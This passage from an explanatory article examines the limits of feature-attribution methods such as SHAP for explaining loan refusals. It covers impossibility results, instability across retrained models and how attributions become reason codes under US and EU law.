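The attributions failed to predict directions partly because the researchers took a positive contribution to mean that a higher value would raise the output. That rule fails even for the bank's linear formula, where the refused applicant's income contributes −12 although more income would help. Dividing the contribution by the income's distance from the baseline, −12 / −4, gives the correct slope of 3. For a linear model, the researchers' rule works if the baseline is the lowest value of every feature, because nobody is below it. Integrated gradients did generally perform better with that baseline than with the average. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers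 every way of reading a contribution.

Researchers make this mistake often enough for it to matter. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of the entry rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

#### Restricting the models or asking the model

The theorem does not apply to a class as narrow as linear models, where a contribution and a distance determine the slope. For any smooth model, the slope at the applicant's feature values correctly gives the effect of very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs.

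They calculate how many runs this takes when the user wants to know whether a feature affects the output at all. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature. If a program tries n random values within a distance δ of the original, it detects an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

and never reports an effect that does not exist. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number grows quickly when several features change together. For ten features, the same settings require about 20,000 runs, which is still practical for a model that answers in milliseconds.

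### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

For a yes-or-no decision, an applicant may want to know whether a feature mattered at all. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses logic to define when a feature matters. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the person's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature never appears in the counterfactual explanations that Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer, because reversing the decision never requires changing it.

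One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples has four yes-or-no features and can be restated in terms of a bank. A program orders a manual check if an application arrived online and exactly one of three documents is missing. Every combination of the four features is equally likely. One applicant applies online with all three documents, so the program orders no check.

| Feature | Shapley value | Relevant? |
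|---|---|---|
| First document present | −0.12 | Yes |
| Second document present | −0.12 | Yes |
| Third document present | −0.12 | Yes |
| Applied online | +0.17 | No |

Applying online has the largest Shapley value, and its sign suggests that it pushed towards a check, even though nobody with all three documents gets a check, online or not. The calculation is correct. The Shapley value also averages over steps where at least one document is still unknown, and in those steps learning that the application arrived online doubles the expected chance of a check.

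Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for any number of features from four up. They start with a function that returns 0 for the chosen case, 1 for every case that differs from it in exactly one feature, and 0 for all others. They then add a switch feature that sets the output to 0 when it is off. In the chosen case the switch is on, but the output would be 0 either way, so the switch is irrelevant. It still gets the largest Shapley value, because the surrounding cases output 1 only when it is on. All the features are independent, so marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same here, and using one instead of the other would not help.

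A feature that guarantees the output on its own can also get a Shapley value of 0, while an irrelevant feature gets a positive one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, the output is 3/2 when x2 = 1 and −1/2 when x2 = 0. When both features are 1, x1 alone guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant. Learning x1 first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and learning it second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x1 gets a Shapley value of 0, while x2 gets 1/4. The paper also gives continuous models with the same problem, so sudden jumps in the output are not the cause.

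*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that, of all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four features, more than 99% have at least one case in which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value. An irrelevant feature ranks first in only 1.9% of the functions. However, these percentages count every logically possible function equally, and most of the functions look nothing like a rule that a bank would use.

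These values correctly describe changes in an expected output, but they become misleading when someone concludes that a feature with a high value helped to settle this particular decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' feature A3 has the same problem, because it adds 10 points to a score but cannot change the decision.

#### A value function for decisions

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames the value function, not the Shapley formula. The proposed remedy uses

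v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the decision, and 0 otherwise

A feature then gets a value of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the manual check example, each document gets 1/3 and applying online gets 0.

The new values still depend on which replacements an analyst allows. In the original loan example, suppose the analyst can replace the applicant's values only with averages. The low income is then sufficient for the refusal, because average tenure would raise the score only to 38. The short tenure is not sufficient, because average income would raise the score to 44, so income gets 1 and tenure gets 0. But if the analyst allows tenures of up to eight years above average, an applicant with the same low income and the longest allowed tenure would score 54 and get the loan. If the analyst also allows similarly high incomes, neither feature is sufficient alone, and each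 gets 1/2.

These values also have no negative signs and add up to 1 instead of the 18-point gap. They suit someone who wants to know what the decision depended on, but they cannot show how many points a low income took away.

### Equally good models with different explanations

A bank could have trained another model that makes the same decisions using different features. Suppose it records each applicant's income twice, from payslips as x1 and from a tax return as x2, and the two always agree. One training run produces the score 50 + 4·x1 and another produces 50 + 4·x2. An applicant with x1 = x2 = −3 scores 38 under both. With marginal values, the contributions of x1 and x2 are −12 and 0 under the first model, and 0 and −12 under the second.

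Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of collinear features can have all of the following properties:

- Faithful: if one feature is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: the ranking has no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of efficiency.)

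The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. The two income models satisfy this assumption. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say x1 above x2. A stable ranking keeps that order for the second model, but that model uses only x2, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Ranking x2 above x1 would likewise be unfaithful to the first model.

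Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is deliberately simple. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often training produces models that reverse the order of two features. If the data and training procedure treat the two features alike, each order is equally likely. An auditor who checks whether postcode ranks above income could then reach opposite conclusions about two versions of the same model.

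#### Why a model favours one of two similar features

The type of model affects how unequal the contributions of correlated features become. Lasso regression usually keeps only one feature of a correlated group, so the others contribute nothing. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use one of two correlated features, it captures most of the information they share, so later trees gain less from using the other.

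For boosting, Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured feature's importance exceeds the other's by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two features. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 5.3. In their simulations, which counted how often trees split on each feature, it was about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. The formula therefore greatly exaggerates the imbalance for these trees, though it correctly predicts that the imbalance grows with correlation. In a random forest, every tree trains separately, so different trees favour different features and the imbalance largely averages out.

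#### Ties and averages over many models

One way to avoid the contradiction is to report the two income features as tied instead of requiring a complete ranking. Mathematicians call a ranking with undecided pairs a partial order. Caraker and colleagues find the ties by training many models and averaging each feature's importance across them, a method they call DASH. Averaging the two sets of contributions in the income example gives −6 for each feature.

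Features with slightly different importance need a large number of models. For a 5% risk of putting the wrong feature first, the required number is about

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference in importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If it is 0.15 of σ, about 120 are necessary.

An average over models describes what the bank's training procedure tends to produce, not the model that refused the applicant. If the bank uses 50 + 4·x1, correcting a mistake in x2 cannot change the score, even though x2 has half of the average contribution. Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP calculates the right values for each model. For debugging a model already in use, they recommend reporting that model's own values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

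### How much explanations vary

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and ranked each model's features by the average size of their SHAP values. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had an unstable order, meaning that more than 10% of the models ranked the pair in the opposite order from the majority. The share was 93% among datasets with at least 20 features. A dataset with hundreds of pairs counts toward these figures even if only one pair is unstable, so they do not mean that most of a ranking is unreliable.

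In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and two models rank their importance in opposite orders 48% of the time. High correlation alone does not make the order unstable. In data on 32,581 real loans, three pairs of features were correlated, but the order within each pair was stable because one feature was clearly more important.

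For the breast cancer data, the table compares the sources of variation by the share of all 435 pairs of features whose order was unstable.

| Model | What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One neural network | Kernel SHAP's random sample of 200 background cases | 4% |
| One neural network | Kernel SHAP's random sample of 50 background cases | 11% |
| 20 neural networks | Random starting point of training | 87% |
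| 50 boosted-tree models | Random choices in training | 23% |
| 50 boosted-tree models | Random choices in training and the choice of test cases | 37% |

For neural networks, retraining changed the attributions far more than Kernel SHAP's random sampling did. If a user repeats the SHAP calculation on one network and gets the same ranking each time, that rules out only variation from sampling, not the larger variation from retraining. LIME's random copies add more noise than Kernel SHAP's sampling, at least in Patel's comparison on income data.

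Fixing the random seed hides the variation without removing it. When Caraker and colleagues switched off the random selection of rows and columns, every seed produced identical boosted trees. But when they trained 50 models on different 80% samples of the data, 45 pairs were still unstable. A bank that updates its model with new customers every few months would see this kind of change.

Averaging attributions over models helps, but sometimes it takes many models. Averages over 25 models still ranked worst perimeter and worst area in different orders 30% of the time. The figure fell to zero for averages over 50 models, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50, so every average of 50 probably contained the same ones. By their formula, about 120 models are needed.

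#### Rankings for one person

Most of these figures concern average importance over many people. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for one person are at least as unstable on average, but they assume that averaging over people leaves the gap between two features unchanged, which need not be true. Suppose half of all people have an unusual value only for the first feature and the other half only for the second. Each person's leading feature then stays the same when the model is retrained, but the two averages may be so close that retraining reverses their order.

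Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 models and compared the explanations for 6,602 refused applicants. For 43.2% of these applicants, the leading reason for refusal depended on which model produced the explanation. The most common swap was between salary and bonus.

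The figure would differ for other data. In another of their simulations with a similar correlation of about 0.7, none of the leading reasons changed. They explain such results by the size of the gap between the features' effects, but their evidence on how large that gap must be is contradictory. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, 48% of comparisons reverse the order in one of their tables and none do in another.

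### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods can also disagree about the same model. Krishna and colleagues showed this in 2022 by comparing six methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means they rank the features in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

More recent comparisons have found widely varying levels of agreement. SHAP and two gradient methods agreed fairly well in Xie and Al-Moubayed's tests. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with their logic-based values on 11 datasets, looking mainly at the five highest-ranked features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset on iris flowers, about 0.3 for census incomes and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated,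 which is too strong for the smaller datasets.

Two methods can disagree when both are correct, and if one is wrong, low agreement does not show which. For an applicant with x1 = −5 and x2 = −1 under the bank's original formula, the slopes are 2 for tenure and 3 for income, so a gradient method ranks income first. The contributions are −10 for tenure and −3 for income, so SHAP ranks tenure first. Both rankings are correct, because another 1,000 euros of income would add more points than another year of tenure, but the short tenure accounts for most of the low score.

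Agreement between methods can be equally uninformative. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, gradient times input and SmoothGrad with very little noise agree because both measure the slope where the function is flat, so both miss the effect of x.

Changing the method does not remove the effects of retraining either. For boosted trees on the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found 41% of pairs unstable with Tree SHAP and 91% with permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs after someone shuffles a feature's values. (The SHAP figure is slightly higher than in the table above because it comes from a separate run.)

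A model's owner can also change its attributions almost at will while barely changing its predictions.

### Checks before relying on an attribution

The right check depends on the conclusion that someone wants to draw.

| Conclusion | Check |
|---|---|
| A higher income would have raised the score | Enter higher incomes and run the model again |
| Tenure was irrelevant to the refusal | Look for a set of features, including tenure, that can reverse the decision only if all of them change |
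| Income counted more than tenure in this model | Repeat the calculation with new random samples and with other reasonable baselines |
| Income is generally the more important of the two | Retrain the model on different samples of the data and compare the rankings |
| The method is suitable for the question | Try it on a model for which the correct answer to that question is known |

The first check is the easiest. In the loan example, raising income from x2 = −4 to x2 = −1 raises the score from 32 to 41, and the bank approves the loan. This shows what the program does with a different number in the income field, but not what would happen if the applicant's circumstances really changed.

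Proving that a feature is irrelevant is harder, because the number of combinations to check doubles with every yes-or-no feature. Létoffé and colleagues note that efficient exact algorithms exist for several types of classifier. For more complex models, they restrict the check to a sample of cases. If a case in the sample differs from the applicant only in tenure and gets a different decision, tenure is relevant. If several features differ, the different decision proves only that at least one of them is relevant. Finding no such case does not prove that tenure is irrelevant, since the sample may not contain the decisive combination.

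To compare feature importance across retrained models, Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models. An analyst calculates the average difference in importance between two features and divides its absolute value by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, they advise treating the order of the two features as unreliable and averaging importance over at least 25 models. Five models can miss moderate instability, so a result above 1.96 does not guarantee that the order is reliable. An applicant cannot run this check because it requires the bank's training data.

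A test with known answers must also be relevant to the question the user wants answered. The bank's original formula has known contributions of −6 and −12, and SHAP reproduces them exactly. This is a reason to trust how SHAP divides a score between features, but it does not test whether a user can predict from −12 that a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues tested predictions of that kind, and SHAP did little better than chance.

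## From feature contributions to the reasons a person is given

To explain a refusal to an applicant, a bank has to turn contributions such as −12 for income and −6 for tenure into a letter with a few short reasons. Someone has to decide which contributions to include, in what order and in what words. American and European law limit these choices.

### Writing the reasons

Lenders call their standard reason texts reason codes. A program can select them in four steps:

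1. Combine features that describe the same thing, and add up their contributions.
2. Rank the groups that moved the score towards refusal, with the largest first.
3. Match each group to a reason text.
4. Keep the first few reasons and drop the rest.

If the bank uses the original formula with the average applicant as the baseline, its letter would list "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and then "length of employment" as its reasons. Both phrases appear on a sample form in Regulation B, which implements the main US law against discrimination in lending.

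Grouping features can change the order of the reasons. Suppose the bank records salary, bonus and rental income separately, with contributions of −5, −4 and −3, and tenure contributes −6. A letter with two reasons would then list tenure and salary. If the three are grouped as income, their total of −12 puts income first. Grouping also makes the letter more stable. A letter that names only income stays the same if retraining swaps salary and bonus, which was the most common change in Caraker and colleagues' simulated loans. But separate entries would tell an applicant more if the bank had recorded their bonus wrongly.

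If features have joint effects, the bank should form the groups before calculating Shapley values, because a group's value can differ from the sum of its features' separate values, as with income and savings in the earlier example.

Matching feature contributions to written reasons removes the numbers. Someone who lost 1 point and someone who lost 20 can both be given the reason "Length of employment", and neither can tell how long they would have needed to be employed.

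The official interpretations of Regulation B say that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A short list is easier to read, but it can leave out a problem that the calculation splits between two features, such as credit history and credit use in Shanklin and colleagues' example.

### Income or tenure first

Regulation B does not require a particular method for selecting reasons from a credit score, but its official interpretations describe two acceptable ones. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

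For the refused loan, these two methods put different reasons first. Compared with all applicants, income comes first. For the second method, suppose again that tenure and income follow a joint normal distribution. Applicants who score exactly 40 then have an average tenure of x1 = −0.8 and an average income of x2 = −2.8. The refused applicant's contributions are

- tenure: 2 · (−3 + 0.8) = −4.4
- income: 3 · (−4 + 2.8) = −3.6

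The contributions add up to −8, matching the 8 points the applicant lacked. Tenure now comes first because people who only just pass also tend to have low incomes, so the applicant's income is much less unusual among them than among all applicants.

Including indirect effects also puts tenure first, even with the average of all applicants as the baseline.

| Method | Tenure | Income | First reason |
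|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal values, all applicants | −6 | −12 | Income |
| Marginal values, applicants scoring 40 | −4.4 | −3.6 | Tenure |
| Conditional values | −14 | −4 | Tenure |
| Symmetric causal values | −15 | −3 | Tenure |
| Asymmetric causal values | −24 | +6 | Tenure |

With asymmetric causal values, income would not appear in the letter at all, although an average income would be enough to get the loan.

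All five rows describe the same formula and the same applicant. A bank that wanted to avoid discussing pay could choose a method that puts tenure first, and every number behind the letter would be correct. A rule that requires accurate reasons therefore does little to determine their order unless it also specifies the baseline and how to treat indirect effects.

### The US duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give an applicant the reasons for refusing credit. According to a letter to members of Congress from the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which works on behalf of low-income consumers, Regulation B and its official interpretations require these reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. Under these rules, a lender may not just refer to its internal standards or state that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score,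 so "your score of 32 was below 40" would not be enough. The reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender actually reviewed, considered or scored.

This last requirement favours direct contributions. If the bank's formula used only income, a letter based on conditional values would still list tenure first, and an applicant might then check the employment record for mistakes instead of the income entry.

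The wording is less decisive for the original formula, because the bank scores both features. The bank could argue that tenure is the principal reason because it also lowers income, but defending that claim would require a causal graph, which marginal values do not need.

The duty also concerns the model that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging contributions over many retrained models when rankings are unstable, but this could give the applicant a reason that played no part in the refusal.

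#### The withdrawn guidance

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on algorithms. It explained that lenders must give applicants specific reasons whether they use machine learning or conventional methods, even if a model is too complicated or opaque to understand. It considered this particularly important for complex models because applicants may not expect a lender to use data from outside their application or credit file.

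Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew nearly 70 guidance documents that day, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push* (2025). It said its aims included easing compliance burdens and reducing overlap with other regulators. The National Consumer Law Center points out that the agency withdrew the documents en masse and did not reject the reasoning in the circulars. ECOA and the requirement for specific reasons still apply, but lenders no longer have an official statement of how the requirement applies to an opaque model.

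#### Decisions outside the duty

A person who is refused a flat or a bank account has weaker rights. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord or bank that used a report from a consumer reporting agency must name the agency and explain how to get a free copy of the file. It does not have to state which items led to the refusal. If it used no such report, the Act does not require a notice. The National Consumer Law Center wants Congress to require reasons in these cases too. It also describes customers whose banks froze their accounts after an automated fraud warning and would not tell them why.

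Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will go further than federal law in some respects. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes.

A list of data does not show which entries mattered most, but it does not require a baseline, and nobody has to cut it to four items. If the bank had entered the applicant's income as x2 = −4 when it was −1, the applicant could find the mistake in the list. Correcting it would raise the score to 41, enough for approval. A letter with the reason "income insufficient" might prompt the same check, but the applicant would not see the wrong figure.

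### The right to an explanation in the EU

European law deals with these explanations mainly through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this information has to include.

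The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a contract for 10 euros a month to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that handled the dispute, the score the agency disclosed to her suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

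An expert whom the Vienna court appointed wanted the agency to disclose much more:

- the personal data it had used for each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information

The EU judges did not adopt this list as a minimum, but held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and she must be able to understand from it which of her personal data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. A company must explain a calculation even when it is complex.

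The standard follows from the purpose of the right. The GDPR allows people to express their view on a fully automated decision and to contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. An applicant might well understand the bank's two-term formula with a sentence of explanation, but could not use a printout of a thousand decision trees.

The word "actually" matters for feature attribution because the judges required the agency to explain how it had reached the real result, including why that result differed from the one disclosed to CK. LIME explains a model through a simpler imitation of it. Such an explanation could fail this requirement if the imitation is inaccurate for the person concerned, which can happen when LIME sorts values into bins.

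The Vienna court had also asked whether a company must tell a person how much each input influenced the rating. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not make this a general requirement, but suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company can therefore meet the standard without calculating Shapley values, at least in a case like this one.

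#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet Austria had refused to give CK more information because it considered its method a trade secret. The judges rejected both full disclosure in every case and a general exception for trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This approach was incompatible with an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

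This procedure also helps establish whether the agency's explanation matches its calculation, which an applicant like CK cannot find out alone. An authority with the formula can run it on her data and compare the result, or change one input at a time to test a claim about that input's influence.

#### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

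The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 has no such limit, so it can also cover a loan refusal by an officer who has looked at the score of 32. But it depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply to credit scoring. Article 86 does not prescribe a method either, and "main elements" leaves as much room for choosing a baseline as "principal reasons" does in the United States.

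### What would change the decision

Telling people how different data would have changed the result, as the EU judges suggested, means giving them a counterfactual explanation, the kind that Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer. For the refused loan, any of these changes to the input fields would bring the score to exactly 40:

| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Income higher by 2,667 euros | 8 |
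| Tenure longer by four years | 8 |
| Income higher by 2,000 euros and tenure longer by one year | 6 + 2 |

None of these figures depends on an average applicant or on a rule for dividing joint effects. Unlike contributions to the score, they change with the threshold. If the bank approved at 35, an extra 1,000 euros of income or 18 months of tenure would be enough.

There are infinitely many such combinations, so the bank has to choose which ones to mention. Choosing the smallest change requires a common scale for comparing four years with 2,667 euros. The bank could divide each change by how much the feature varies among applicants, or estimate how hard each change would be for this person, and the two scales can lead to different answers. Counterfactuals also do not show how the applicant compares with others, so someone who wants to know whether their income or tenure is unusually low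 needs contributions or the data themselves.

A precise answer can reveal part of the model. An applicant can work out from the first two rows that 1,000 euros counts as much as 18 months of tenure. If the letter also contains the score and the threshold, the applicant can calculate both weights, 3 and 2. The bank might call this a trade secret, though in the EU it would have to make that argument to an authority or a court. Two or three counterfactuals reveal much less about a complex model.

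#### Changing a field and changing a life

Counterfactuals about input fields are what an applicant needs to dispute a mistake, because correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. They are less suitable as advice. If the bank replaces the applicant's tenure with the average and keeps the income, the score is 38 and the bank still refuses the loan. If the applicant really had an average tenure and their income changed as a result, to x2 = 2, the score would be 56.

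The time the applicant would have to wait therefore depends on how much another year in the job raises income.

| Effect of another year on income | Points per year | Years needed to reach 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 euros | 5 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 euros | 8 | 1 |

The first row applies if income and tenure are correlated only because better-paid people stay longer, or because something else affects both. The last row applies if the whole correlation comes from tenure raising income. The same data fit both cases, so the bank cannot tell from its records alone whether to advise the applicant to come back in one year or in four.

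Advice about income can even make the score worse. An applicant who reads "income insufficient" may look for a better-paid job. The applicant has been in the current job for five years, three less than the average of eight, and a new job would reduce this tenure to zero. With 2,667 euros more income, the new score would be

50 + 2 · (−8) + 3 · (−4 + 2.667) = 30

This score is 2 points lower than before, although the applicant has done what the counterfactual seemed to recommend. The new job would have to pay 6,000 euros more to bring the score to 40, while a raise of only 2,667 euros from the current employer would be enough.

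A bank that gives advice should therefore consider which actions are realistic and what else each one changes. It should also make clear that a counterfactual describes the current model. If the bank raises its threshold to 45 during the year, an applicant who follows the advice to wait and reaches 40 will be refused again.

### Reasons that hide unequal effects

A letter can give accurate reasons and useful advice but omit what someone needs to recognise discrimination. In the earlier variant of the loan example, the refusal depended on a career break that the bank never asked about. The letter would correctly list only income and length of employment.

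In *Reducing the incidence of biased algorithmic decisions through feature importance transparency*, Ebrahimi, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people recognise such cases when they can see which features a program uses and how heavily it weights them. In their online experiment, a fictitious tool recommended employees for a training programme linked to promotion. Some of the biased recommendations discriminated directly, treating people less favourably on protected grounds such as gender. Others discriminated indirectly, through an apparently neutral criterion that disadvantaged a protected group.

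Showing the features and weights was effective against direct discrimination but helped little against indirect discrimination. Anyone who sees gender in a list of selection criteria has a reason to object, but a criterion such as uninterrupted employment looks harmless unless the reader knows whom it affects.

As a remedy, Ebrahimi and colleagues proposed showing aggregated demographic information alongside the feature weights, and they also tested this combination. For the loan, the bank could report how many applicants with and without a career break it approves. A large gap would not prove that the breaks caused it, but it would give a reviewer reason to look more closely at tenure. The bank would first need to collect data on career breaks, which it does not currently do.

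The experiment used an invented tool and concerned recommendations about other people, so it applies more directly to a manager or loan officer who reviews a program's suggestions than to a refused applicant. The applicant is probably less able to notice a pattern, since a letter about one decision doesn't describe decisions about other people.

#### Employment records as proxies

Tenure is the kind of information that concerns American regulators. In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned about AI in lending. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. In an earlier speech (Federal Reserve, 2023), Barr said that some new data sources can indicate whether a person without a standard credit history is creditworthy, and that machine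 learning could use them to extend credit to more people.

The same record can help some applicants and hurt others. Years of rent paid on time may help someone who has never had a credit card, while gaps in employment may count against people who cared for children. A reason code such as "length of employment" does not show whether the record helps or hurts a group of applicants. Finding out requires an audit with data on many people.

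#### The 2026 change to US fair-lending rules

US law has long distinguished between disparate treatment, where a lender treats people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, where a neutral practice has worse results for a protected group. Regulation B recognised disparate impact through an "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes this test, effective 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

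The CFPB has taken the position that ECOA does not cover disparate impact for the first time in the law's nearly 50 years, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. Opponents have asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to strike down the rule, the National Consumer Law Center reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

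The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders can design for groups that have had trouble getting credit. The CFPB later withdrew its 2020 advice on setting up these programmes, describing it as "now outdated", Law360 reports in *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to focus on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination under the new rule, but to keep analyzing disparate impact because the Fair Housing Act still prohibits it.

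Suppose most applicants with career breaks are women, and the bank's use of tenure leads it to refuse women more often. If the loan is a mortgage, the applicant could still rely on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. For a car loan, the applicant would need evidence of disparate treatment under the CFPB's reading of ECOA, for example that the bank chose tenure as a stand-in for sex. The contributions of −6 and −12 would be the same in either case and would not show why the bank chose to score tenure.
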